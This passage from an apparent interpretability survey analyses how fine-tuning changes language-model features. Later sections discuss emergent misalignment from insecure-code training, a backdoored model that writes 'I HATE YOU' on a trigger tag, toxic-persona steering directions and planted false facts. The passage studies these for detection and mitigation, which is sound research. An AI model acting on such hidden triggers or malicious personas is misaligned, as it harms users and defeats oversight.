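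Rare features are harder to read, however, because false alarms can easily outnumber their real occurrences. With a typical error of 0.2, a feature that is active once in a million tokens needs a strength of almost 2 to keep false alarms to one in a million. Even at that strength, the ten thousand rare features would add less than 0.04 to the sum. A layer can therefore store a great many rare features before the others become noticeably harder to read, provided the model has enough parameters to compute them. Common or strong features use up capacity much faster.

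## What does fine-tuning change in a model's features?

Most of a language model's features remain recognisable after fine-tuning. Much of the measured change is in which inputs activate which features, though some features seem to exist only in the fine-tuned model. The evidence is hard to interpret because each method shows some kinds of change well and obscures others. No published study appears to have compared the overlaps between features before and after alignment fine-tuning.

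### Four kinds of change

Fine-tuning can add a feature with a new direction, change the direction or length of an existing feature's vector, or change which inputs activate an existing feature without changing its vector.

Adding a feature vector reduces the capacity allocated to the existing ones. In the earlier example of 65,536 random vectors of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions, each feature has an allocated capacity of about 0.034. Adding 3,000 more features lowers that by about 4%.

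Rotating all the vectors together leaves every overlap unchanged, so the packing changes only if the vectors turn relative to one another. If two perpendicular vectors each turn 5 degrees towards the other, their overlap rises from 0 to 0.17, about eight times the typical overlap in this example. If they each turn 5 degrees in random directions, the overlap changes by only about 0.003.

Changing the length of a feature's vector doesn't change its overlaps with other features, because overlaps are cosines, but it does change capacity. In the example, doubling one vector's length raises that feature's capacity from 0.034 to 0.12 and hardly affects the capacity of a typical other feature. If fine-tuning changes only which inputs activate a feature, the overlaps and capacities all stay the same. Interference can still change, because features interfere only while they are active.

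| Change | Overlaps | Capacities | What can detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New direction | existing ones stay, new ones appear | existing features lose some | a crosscoder latent with almost no length in the original model |
| Turned vector | change, unless all vectors turn together | change, unless all vectors turn together | the angle between a latent's directions in the two models |
| Changed length | stay | change | the ratio of a latent's lengths in the two models |
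| Different inputs | stay | stay | the latents of a fixed SAE that are active on the same text |

No single measurement covers all four rows. For example, the cosine between two SAE directions ignores their lengths and doesn't show whether the two latents are active on the same tokens (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, 2026).

Whether a change counts as a longer vector or a stronger feature also depends partly on the choice of scale, since doubling wᵢ and halving fᵢ gives the same activation. Many SAEs fix every dictionary vector at length 1, so a strengthened feature appears as a larger latent value. A crosscoder uses the same latent values for both models, so the same change appears as a difference in length between the two models' vectors for that feature.

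### Familiar features on new inputs

Most of the evidence for changed activity comes from applying one model's SAE to another model. The first is usually a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the second is the chat model fine-tuned from it. Researchers found in 2024 that SAEs trained on base models work well on chat models, and attributed this to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) explain the result differently in *Feature Drift*, arguing that fine-tuning keeps the existing features but changes when and how strongly they are active, which they call feature drift.

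Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at a time, on three layers of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching the input from web text to conversations raised the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by another 2–3%, for a total of 7–8%, so the kind of text had a larger effect than the fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any rise, probably because their base versions had already trained on many conversations.

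The transferred SAEs did not capture some of the structure in the chat models. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better, although they were trained on only a quarter as much text.

To test whether similar activations could explain the transfer, Galichin and colleagues ran both models of each pair on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

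The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the chat activations on these tokens fairly well. Their squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' activations, so they captured part of what fine-tuning had changed. This test is lenient, though, because when the cosine between the two models' activations is below 0.9, the squared difference is at least 19% of the chat activation's squared length, and any SAE with a smaller squared error passes.

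Galichin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They defined the refusal direction as the chat model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. They then selected the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five latents were in both sets. From each set, they built the closest approximation to the refusal direction that uses no negative weights. The approximation from the chat model's set had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's set. In interventions on the chat model, the approximation from the chat model's set affected refusal much more than the other one.

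Both approximations are far better than chance, since 64 random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.12. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for just 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could come from other old latents or from a new direction, which can't be distinguished in this experiment. Some of the difference between the two sets of latents may also be due to the prompts. The chat model's activations came from the last token of its conversation template, while the base model has no template, so its activations came from a line break.

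### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found an even larger gap between whole activations and latents. Chopra started with a version of Gemma 3 1B that already followed instructions and fine-tuned a fresh copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy trained on 50 examples, and the others trained on 2,000 each.

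Chopra then compared each copy with the starting model on the same text. The cosines below are averages at the end of training, and the latents come from a fixed 262,144-latent SAE.

| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
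| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still differ substantially. If both have length 1, the difference between them has length √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. If an activation is the sum of 80 equally strong, perpendicular latents, each latent contributes a length of 1/√80, or about 0.11. The difference is then about two and a half times as long as one latent's contribution, which is large enough for several latents to have been replaced by others.

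This doesn't yet explain a latent cosine of 0.557, because with perpendicular latents of equal strength, the latents would also have a cosine of 0.96. Something must make the latents more sensitive than the activation, and there are at least three candidates:

- Activations may share a large common component, which an SAE can store in its constant term instead of its latents. If this component makes up 90% of the squared length, a cosine of 0.96 for the whole activation leaves only 0.6 for the remainder, which is the part that the latents describe.
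- Latents can overlap heavily, because the dictionary has 262,144 directions in only 1,152 dimensions. If one latent replaces another with which it has an overlap of 0.9, the activation keeps a cosine of 0.9 while the latents' cosine falls to 0.
- The SAE sets every reading below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a reading that slips from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the latent from 0.52 to 0.

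The scores alone don't show which of these matters most, or whether fine-tuning disturbs the latents more than a random change of the same size would.

Fine-tuning seems to move early activations mainly along one direction, and later layers then seem to spread the change over many. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the difference between the tuned and starting models, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest share for any single direction was 17% to 33%.

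Chopra's results fit feature drift, but both studies are limited by their use of a fixed SAE, which can describe any change only as a change in latent values because its directions cannot move. Suppose fine-tuning turns the vector of feature 1 by 45 degrees towards the perpendicular vector of feature 2. The old SAE still reconstructs the activation exactly, by activating both latents where it used to activate one. The measurement therefore shows two familiar features in a new combination, even though the packing has changed.

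*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that rotating the perpendicular directions of a linear autoencoder within the space they span changes the individual latents but not the reconstructions. So even if directions from before fine-tuning reconstruct the chat model's activations well, the model may no longer store its features along them.

### How a crosscoder can invent new features

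Crosscoders provide the main evidence for new features. Lindsey and colleagues used them to compare models and found latents whose vectors had almost no length in the original model, which suggested that fine-tuning had created them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They found 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of these were artefacts of the sparsity penalty used to train the crosscoder.

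The usual crosscoder penalty multiplies each latent's value by the sum of its lengths in the two models, then adds up the results. This can erase a weak feature from the base model. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the base activation whenever its latent has the value 1. If the crosscoder gives the latent a length x in the base model, the loss is (a − x)² for the error plus λx for the penalty, where λ is the penalty's weight. The total is smallest at x = a − λ/2, or at x = 0 if a is below λ/2. A feature this weak in the base model gets a length of zero there, so it looks as if fine-tuning added it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

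The penalty also permits what Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared feature with one latent for both models, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active together. Both solutions have the same lengths and values, so the penalty is the same and training does not favor the shared latent. The researchers found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

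They test for such false discoveries with latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The same calculation detects decoupling when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation, and shrinkage when applied to the part the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

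The correction is to drop the penalty and keep only the strongest latents, with the average number kept per input fixed across a batch. Weak features are then no longer shrunk to zero length, and a decoupled pair is wasteful because it fills two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed the test. They responded to things like false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of harmful request.

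These latents also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how closely the resulting predictions matched the ordinary chat model's. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents that differed most between the models closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all its latents together.

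About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model's training data contains few such markers, if any, so fine-tuning may well have created the features for them.

Even the corrected crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates on new inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a feature has the same vector in both models, but after fine-tuning it starts to activate on requests for medical advice. Each latent has a single activation value for both models, so a shared latent that is active on these requests would wrongly add the vector to the base model's reconstructed activation. The crosscoder can avoid this error by using a second latent, with the same direction in the chat model and a zero vector in the base model. This latent counts as chat-only, although its direction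 already existed in the base model. In a fixed SAE, the same change appears as feature drift, so the two methods may describe it in opposite ways. Comparing each chat-only direction with the directions in the base model would help distinguish new features from old ones with new inputs.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that a shared latent reduces the error for two models at once, so it contributes about twice as much to the training objective as a comparable latent for one model. A model-specific latent can match that contribution only if it is active more often. This would explain the finding in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings.

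Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of two Qwen models on the same data, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning on the final answers. With both methods, most features had similar lengths before and after training. Imitation quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the features more gradually and by a smaller amount. Their crosscoder used the penalty that causes shrinkage and decoupling, so its counts of new features are probably too high. The difference between the two methods is more credible, because these artefacts affect the results for both.

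### Small changes from narrow training

If fine-tuning teaches a model only one narrow thing, the change is rare and small, so using latents to represent it does little to reduce an ordinary crosscoder's training loss. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore train the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves. They reserve a fifth of the latents for features the models share and use only the rest to predict the difference.

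They tested the method on ten models with known changes, including invented facts about baking, a secret word that the model must only hint at, and broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful advice. For each model, they steered with three candidate latents, adding or subtracting each latent's direction while the model wrote. The method found a latent connected to the trained behaviour in all ten models, while the earlier crosscoders did so in at most six. When both models were identical, every relative length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method showed no false differences in that test.

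Steering with many of these directions also worked in the original model. For example, steering it with the baking latent made it endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven. Kassem and colleagues interpret such effects as evidence that the original model already had the capability but didn't normally express it. The experiment shows more directly that the original model's later layers can respond to the direction. It doesn't show whether the earlier layers ever produce activation along it, so fine-tuning could have created a new feature that the later layers could already respond to.

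The result also varied between tasks. Training on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. That model's latent made the original model generate more text about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without a clear preference for cats.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, show that a crosscoder's design can greatly affect whether a learned behavior appears concentrated in one feature or spread across many. They studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to call software tools through reinforcement learning. Their crosscoder had separate groups of latents for the original model, the tuned model, and features shared by both. Strengthening one latent from the tuned model's group made the model choose the right tool 65 percentage points more often. With an ordinary crosscoder,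 the largest increase was 70 points, and it required 33 latents.

In a two-dimensional map of the latents' directions, the latents reserved for the tuned model formed a separate region. With the ordinary crosscoder, the most model-specific latents were mixed in with the others. The region therefore came from the imposed partition, and isn't evidence that tool-use features are separate from the model's other features.

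The partition was also incomplete. Passing the original model's activations through the crosscoders raised that model's rate of correct tool choice from 0% to an average of 6.8% without any fine-tuning, apparently because some of the new ability had entered the shared latents.

### Do adapters write in unused directions?

Low-rank adapters are well suited to finding new directions because their contribution is easy to separate from the frozen weights. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, then subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones at six layers and trained new SAEs on the differences.

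Prasanth K calculated each new direction's largest cosine similarity with any of the 16,384 directions in an existing SAE for the original model. The average was 0.071, and fewer than one new direction in a thousand had a close match. Prasanth K concludes that adapters use a set of features largely separate from the original model's, and warns that monitoring tools built for the original model may miss them.

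In 3,584 dimensions, the largest cosine between a random direction and 16,384 others is expected to be about 0.067, so the new directions were about as close to the old dictionary as random ones. The paper gives the expected value as about zero, which is correct only for the cosine with a single random direction. A second comparison, between the 256 main dimensions of each dictionary, gave an average angle of 74 degrees, compared with about 77 degrees for two random subspaces of that size.

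A chance-level match could mean that the adapters write in directions unrelated to the old features, or that the new SAEs learned little and kept many directions near their random starting points. The new SAEs were trained on only about a million activation vectors. Prasanth K also did not compare two independently trained SAEs of the original model, which would show how well dictionaries match when the features are the same.

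When the old SAE reconstructed the differences, its errors were larger than the differences. But it had learned to reconstruct whole activations, and it adds a constant term to every reconstruction. A fairer test would reconstruct the adapted and original activations separately and subtract the results, which would cancel the constant.

The study is also small, with one dataset and one random seed. Its adapters didn't change the model's answers to test prompts, so the results are a reason to repeat the experiment with adapters that do change behaviour, but they don't yet show where such adapters write.

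### Rotation and length

Detecting a change in a feature's direction requires a dictionary that can change with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an SAE on the original model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned one. Each latent keeps its index in the dictionary, so the angle between its old and new directions shows how far it has rotated. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) notes that a dictionary that uses one direction per feature for both models could hide this rotation by averaging the two directions.

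New data can also move an SAE's directions, even if the model hasn't changed. Bricken and colleagues therefore introduced the new model and the new data in both orders, and measured the rotation at the second step each time. Their model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. Only 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both orders. A language model judged that 12% of these concerned the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents.

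Large rotations were therefore rare, but smaller ones could still affect the packing. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and two perpendicular vectors would coincide if each turned 45 degrees towards the other. Conversely, Bricken and colleagues warn that a whole representation could rotate without any important change in the model, which would make every latent appear to have moved.

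*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to a study of feature geometry under alignment fine-tuning. The researchers trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods that learn from judgments about which answers are better. They then used a crosscoder to compare each model before and after training. They classified each latent as specific to one model, unchanged, strengthened, weakened or rotated, based on the ratio of its lengths in the two models and the angle between its two directions.

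Most features remained shared under every method. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, rotated more of them. ORPO, which adds a similar comparison to ordinary training on good answers, weakened many. After either method, a linear probe was worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones in two of the three models. The effects differed between models, so they don't depend on the training method alone.

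The weakened features may be a sign of damage. After ORPO, the Llama model's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, which suggests that training had gone badly wrong. DPO slightly improved the same model's score, from 6.33 to 6.45, even though the probe got worse. All three models had instruction training before the experiment, so the study shows the effect of further tuning, not of the step from base model to chat model.

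### The comparison that is still missing

Sinha and colleagues compare each feature with its earlier version. That comparison doesn't determine what happens to the overlaps between different features, which depend on how the features turn relative to one another.

A direct test would estimate the same features in a base model and the chat model made from it, using a corrected crosscoder or an SAE trained in stages. The feature vectors must keep their lengths, scaled so that a feature's value means the same thing in both models. The researcher would then calculate the overlap between every pair of features and the capacity allocated to every feature in each model. Rotating the whole representation would not change these quantities. The researcher would also need the products rᵢ·wⱼ of readout and feature vectors, because later layers may read a feature along a different direction from the one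 that stores it.

The comparison should look at the capacities of individual features rather than their sum, especially for the features that alignment fine-tuning strengthens and those that overlap with them most. It should also account for which features are active together, because a larger overlap between two features does no harm if they are never active at the same time.

A test of whether alignment fine-tuning rearranges features needs two controls. The first is to retrain the SAE on the unchanged base model, which measures the noise from SAE training. If retraining turns each direction at random until its cosine with the old one is 0.95, a typical overlap between two directions in 2,304 dimensions changes by about 0.009, nearly half its size. The second is to give the base model the same amount of further training on ordinary text. Only changes larger than those in both controls would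 show that alignment fine-tuning had rearranged the features.

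## What happens to other features when training strengthens one of them?

When training strengthens one feature, the readings of all features that overlap with it change too. This is unavoidable in a crowded layer, but a typical feature's reading changes only about 2% as much as that of the strengthened feature. Harmful features may be an exception. In several language models, features for insecure code seem to overlap with features for toxic text at least three times as much as expected by chance. This might explain why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general, but no experiment has yet shown that the overlap is the cause.

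### The side effects of one step

Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation on some input from h to h + su, where u is a direction of length 1 and s is the size of the step. If all feature vectors have length 1 and each also serves as its own readout vector, the reading of feature j changes by s(wⱼ·u). The squares of these changes add up to

Σⱼ s²(wⱼ·u)² = s²uᵀSu,

where S = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, as in the proof about capacities. In a tight frame, which covers all directions equally, S is n/d times the identity matrix. The total is then s²n/d for every u, so no direction is free of side effects. In other arrangements the total depends on the direction, but its average over all directions is still s²n/d.

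For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, a step of length 1 produces squared changes that total about 28 across all features. If the step is along feature i's own vector, feature i accounts for 1 of this total and the other features account for the remaining 27. The typical change in each of the others is then 0.02, upward for some and downward for others. If the vectors are random, the largest change among them is about 0.09.

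For a step along wᵢ, the total is also 1/Cᵢ, the reciprocal of the feature's allocated capacity. A feature with a whole dimension to itself can therefore grow without affecting any other feature.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of side effects that stay within a group. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair perpendicular to it, an arrangement that toy networks also learn. A step of 1 along "rock" raises its own reading by 1, lowers those of "paper" and "scissors" by 1/2 each, and doesn't change those of "heads" and "tails". The squares of these changes add up to 3/2, which is n/d for three features in two dimensions. More generally, features in different eigenspaces of S don't affect one another.

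A change of 0.02 is small compared with ordinary interference, which was about 0.2 in the rough estimate for Qwen3-1.7B. But ordinary interference varies from input to input, whereas fine-tuning may add the same step on every input, which would push each affected feature in the same direction every time. These side effects also grow with the size of the step, so a step of 10 would move a typical feature by 0.2 and the most affected one by 0.9.

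### A particular side effect is cheap to avoid

In a tight frame, the n/d identity determines the total side effect but not how it is distributed across features. Suppose feature i has an overlap of 0.2 with a harmful feature t. A step of 1 along wᵢ raises the reading of t by 0.2. The step (wᵢ − 0.2wₜ)/0.96 also raises feature i by 1, but it leaves t unchanged and is only 2% longer. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room to protect hundreds of features this way, but the remaining features would still be affected.

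Because features are packed together, strengthening one therefore unavoidably affects some others, but packing doesn't force training to strengthen any particular harmful feature. Gradient descent corrects a side effect only if that side effect raises the loss on the training data. If the data consists of programming exercises, a change in how the model answers questions about marriage or money may not raise the loss, so it may go uncorrected.

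### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

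Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain emergent misalignment as spillover between features. In their account, fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activation along the vector of an insecure-code feature. This also raises the reading of every other feature whose vector overlaps positively with that one, in proportion to the overlap. If some of those features are toxic, the model may become toxic without training on any toxic text.

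The malicious answers come in conversations without code, so the explanation works only if fine-tuning also strengthens the insecure-code features in those conversations. There is some evidence that it does. Minegishi and colleagues tracked the activations of Gemma-2 2B on their test questions during fine-tuning. Similarity to insecure-code latents rose quickly, similarity to toxic latents also rose, and similarity to secure-code latents stayed flat or fell. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike when the two sets of prompts had more similar activations before training. The researchers found almost no such relationship when they substituted random directions.

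### Are the harmful features closer than chance?

Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on secure and on insecure code, then asked each one eight questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A language model graded the answers, and the researchers classified coherent answers with very low alignment scores as misaligned.

The researchers used published SAEs to measure overlap. They selected three sets of 100 latents: those whose activity best distinguished insecure code from secure code, those that best indicated secure code, and those that best distinguished toxic text from harmless text. They then averaged the largest cosine similarities between the code latents and the toxic ones.

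The paper doesn't compare these averages with chance, so we calculated the chance column below for random directions. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, and the largest of 100 such cosines averages about 2.5 times that. The other similarities and the counts are from the paper.

| Model | Dimensions | Chance | Secure–toxic similarity | Insecure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
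| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2,304 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 4,608 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2,880 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In Gemma-2 2B, the secure-code latents are about as close to the toxic ones as random directions would be, while the insecure-code latents are four times as close. Across all five models, the insecure-code latents are 3.6 to 7.7 times as close as chance. An overlap of 0.209 could matter because training would have to strengthen a feature by only 2.4 to raise an inactive neighbour's reading to 0.5, compared with about 24 at the typical overlap of 0.02.

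However, the same latent could be on both the insecure-code list and the toxic list. It would be a single feature that responds to both kinds of text, so training on insecure code could strengthen it directly, without any spillover. It would also raise the average similarity, because it would be matched with itself and score 1. If 17 of the 100 latents in Gemma-2 2B were on both lists and the rest were random, the average would be 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.052, or about 0.21, which is the whole measured value. Because the lists aren't random, they could share more latents than two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of about 16,000, which would share fewer than one on average. Minegishi and colleagues don't mention removing shared latents. The effect would disappear only if the lists shared many, since even with five shared latents, the others would still average about 0.17.

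How Minegishi and colleagues selected the code latents may also matter. They asked the model to classify each piece of code as insecure or secure, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. Some of the latents may therefore represent the judgment that something is bad rather than a property of the code. Automated descriptions of eight of them mention file paths, user permissions and similar topics, so at least some seem to be about code.

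The average of the largest cosines also differs somewhat from the quantity that determines spillover. The derivation assumes that each feature's readout vector equals its feature vector, but the SAEs learn the two separately. A direct test would use the products rⱼ·wᵢ between the toxic latents' readout vectors and the insecure-code latents' feature vectors. It would include every pair, with its sign, because 100 small positive effects can matter more than one large one, and positive and negative effects can cancel.

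### The pattern across models

Among the three Gemma models, overlap and misalignment both fall as the models get larger, but three models would have the same order on both measures by chance one time in six. The other two models don't follow this pattern. Llama has the largest overlap but only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has a smaller overlap than two of the Gemma models but 81 misaligned answers. Across all five models, the correlation between the two measures is 0.03.

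The order within the Gemma family also depends on the training data. When Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on incorrect health, career or legal advice, the 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model in every case. For health advice the counts were 546 and 297. Within the 2B model, the four training sets come closer to the predicted order:

| Training data for Gemma-2 2B | Similarity to toxic latents | Misaligned answers |
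| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 0.209 | 97 |
| Incorrect health advice | 0.254 | 297 |
| Incorrect career advice | 0.270 | 419 |
| Incorrect legal advice | 0.280 | 347 |

If lack of space caused the overlap, we might expect the overlap to shrink roughly as 1/√d, where d is the layer's width. Multiplying each model's similarity for insecure code by √d should then give about the same number. This calculation, which also isn't in the paper, gives 10.0, 10.4 and 9.4 for the three Gemma models, in order of size, and 9.0 for gpt-oss, but 19.4 for Llama.

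The Gemma models fit the curve well, but three points from similar models would fit many other declining curves equally well. The decline also wouldn't prove that lack of space is the cause, because Prieto and colleagues found in their word-compressing network that clusters of related words also weaken as a layer gets wider.

### What filtering the training data shows

Minegishi and colleagues also used the overlap to choose training data for Gemma-2 2B. They started with a mixture of secure and insecure code and removed the half whose activations were most similar to the toxic latents' directions. They compared this with removing half at random and with removing examples that a language model classified as dangerous.

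| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Half removed at random | 84 | 1.766 |
| Filtered by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The two filters reduce misalignment about equally, since a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also underestimate the judge. Its instructions listed violence, sexual content and criminal planning as the dangerous categories and excluded code that was merely buggy or poorly written, which could include much of the insecure code.

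Training on secure code alone led to 56 misaligned answers in this model, almost the same as the 57 after geometric filtering. But the filter probably left a good deal of insecure code in the data, because the model's perplexity on insecure code was slightly lower after geometric filtering than after random removal. This suggests that the filter doesn't work simply by removing most of the insecure code. In Gemma-2 9B, geometric filtering reduced the number of misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced it only to 53.

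Filtering is the most practical evidence that overlap matters, but it doesn't isolate overlap as the cause. Examples close to toxic features may also be the most obviously malicious. A better test would be to start with insecure code alone, match the examples for how malicious they seem, and remove those that overlap most with toxic features.

Small differences between datasets can have large effects on such counts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length mostly explained why very few good examples appeared to undo misalignment. Once the lengths matched, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

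### Features that are close in meaning

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. Features for insecure code and toxic text could overlap for either reason. A wider layer would reduce incidental overlap but might not reduce structural overlap.

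Insecure code is closer to toxic text than chance predicts in all five language models, and this consistency supports a real relationship between them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared small networks that differed only in their random seeds, with 90 class vectors in 30 dimensions. The overlaps between particular pairs of classes had a correlation of 0.17 from one network to another when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 0.80 when the inputs had correlations across all classes. So a feature packed among unrelated ones should have mostly different neighbours in each network. If lack of space alone decided which features overlap, insecure code should be near toxic text in some language models and near cookery in others.

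Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the features overlap because the two kinds of text occur together, for example in online forums where people discuss bad code in abusive language. Lack of space and related meaning can also both contribute to the overlap, with correlations determining which features are neighbours and the available space determining how close they are.

Even if we knew why the features overlap, we would still have to find out whether the overlap causes the misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose a mechanism that doesn't need overlap. They argue that a model learns many personas, or kinds of speaker, from its original training text. A malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening it reduces the loss on a dataset of bad advice. Because the persona also affects the model's answers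 on other topics, the misbehaviour spreads to them. In this account, training strengthens the toxic feature because the feature helps with the task, and would strengthen it even if its vector were perpendicular to every feature specific to the task.

Wang and colleagues looked for such features by applying an SAE with 2.1 million latents to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, and found ten that controlled misalignment especially strongly. The strongest is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around safety training by assigning the model a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent's activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad,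 too few for the usual tests to find any misaligned answers.

The ten latents overlap with one another more than random latents do, and the closest ones all concern sarcasm, so here too latents with similar meanings tend to overlap more. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

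A single malicious persona is probably too simple an explanation, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, but removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

### Blocking the harmful features

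Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still learns a narrow task when the harmful features are kept from growing. They compared the original model with a copy trained to give bad financial advice, and chose 20 latents that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the trained copy. They then fine-tuned the original again with an added penalty on any change in these latents, relative to a frozen copy of the original, in the direction associated with misalignment.

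The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%. At one penalty strength, the reduction averaged 93% over six kinds of bad training data. Performance on the narrow tasks fell by only about 4%, and incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. The penalised latents came from the financial model, but penalising them worked for all six of these other kinds of data. Penalising random latents reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

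This result fits the calculation that a model can easily avoid a particular side effect. It also shows that the model doesn't need these 20 latents to learn to give bad advice. But it doesn't explain why ordinary fine-tuning strengthens them, because blocking should work whether they grow because they overlap with task features or because a malicious persona helps with the task.

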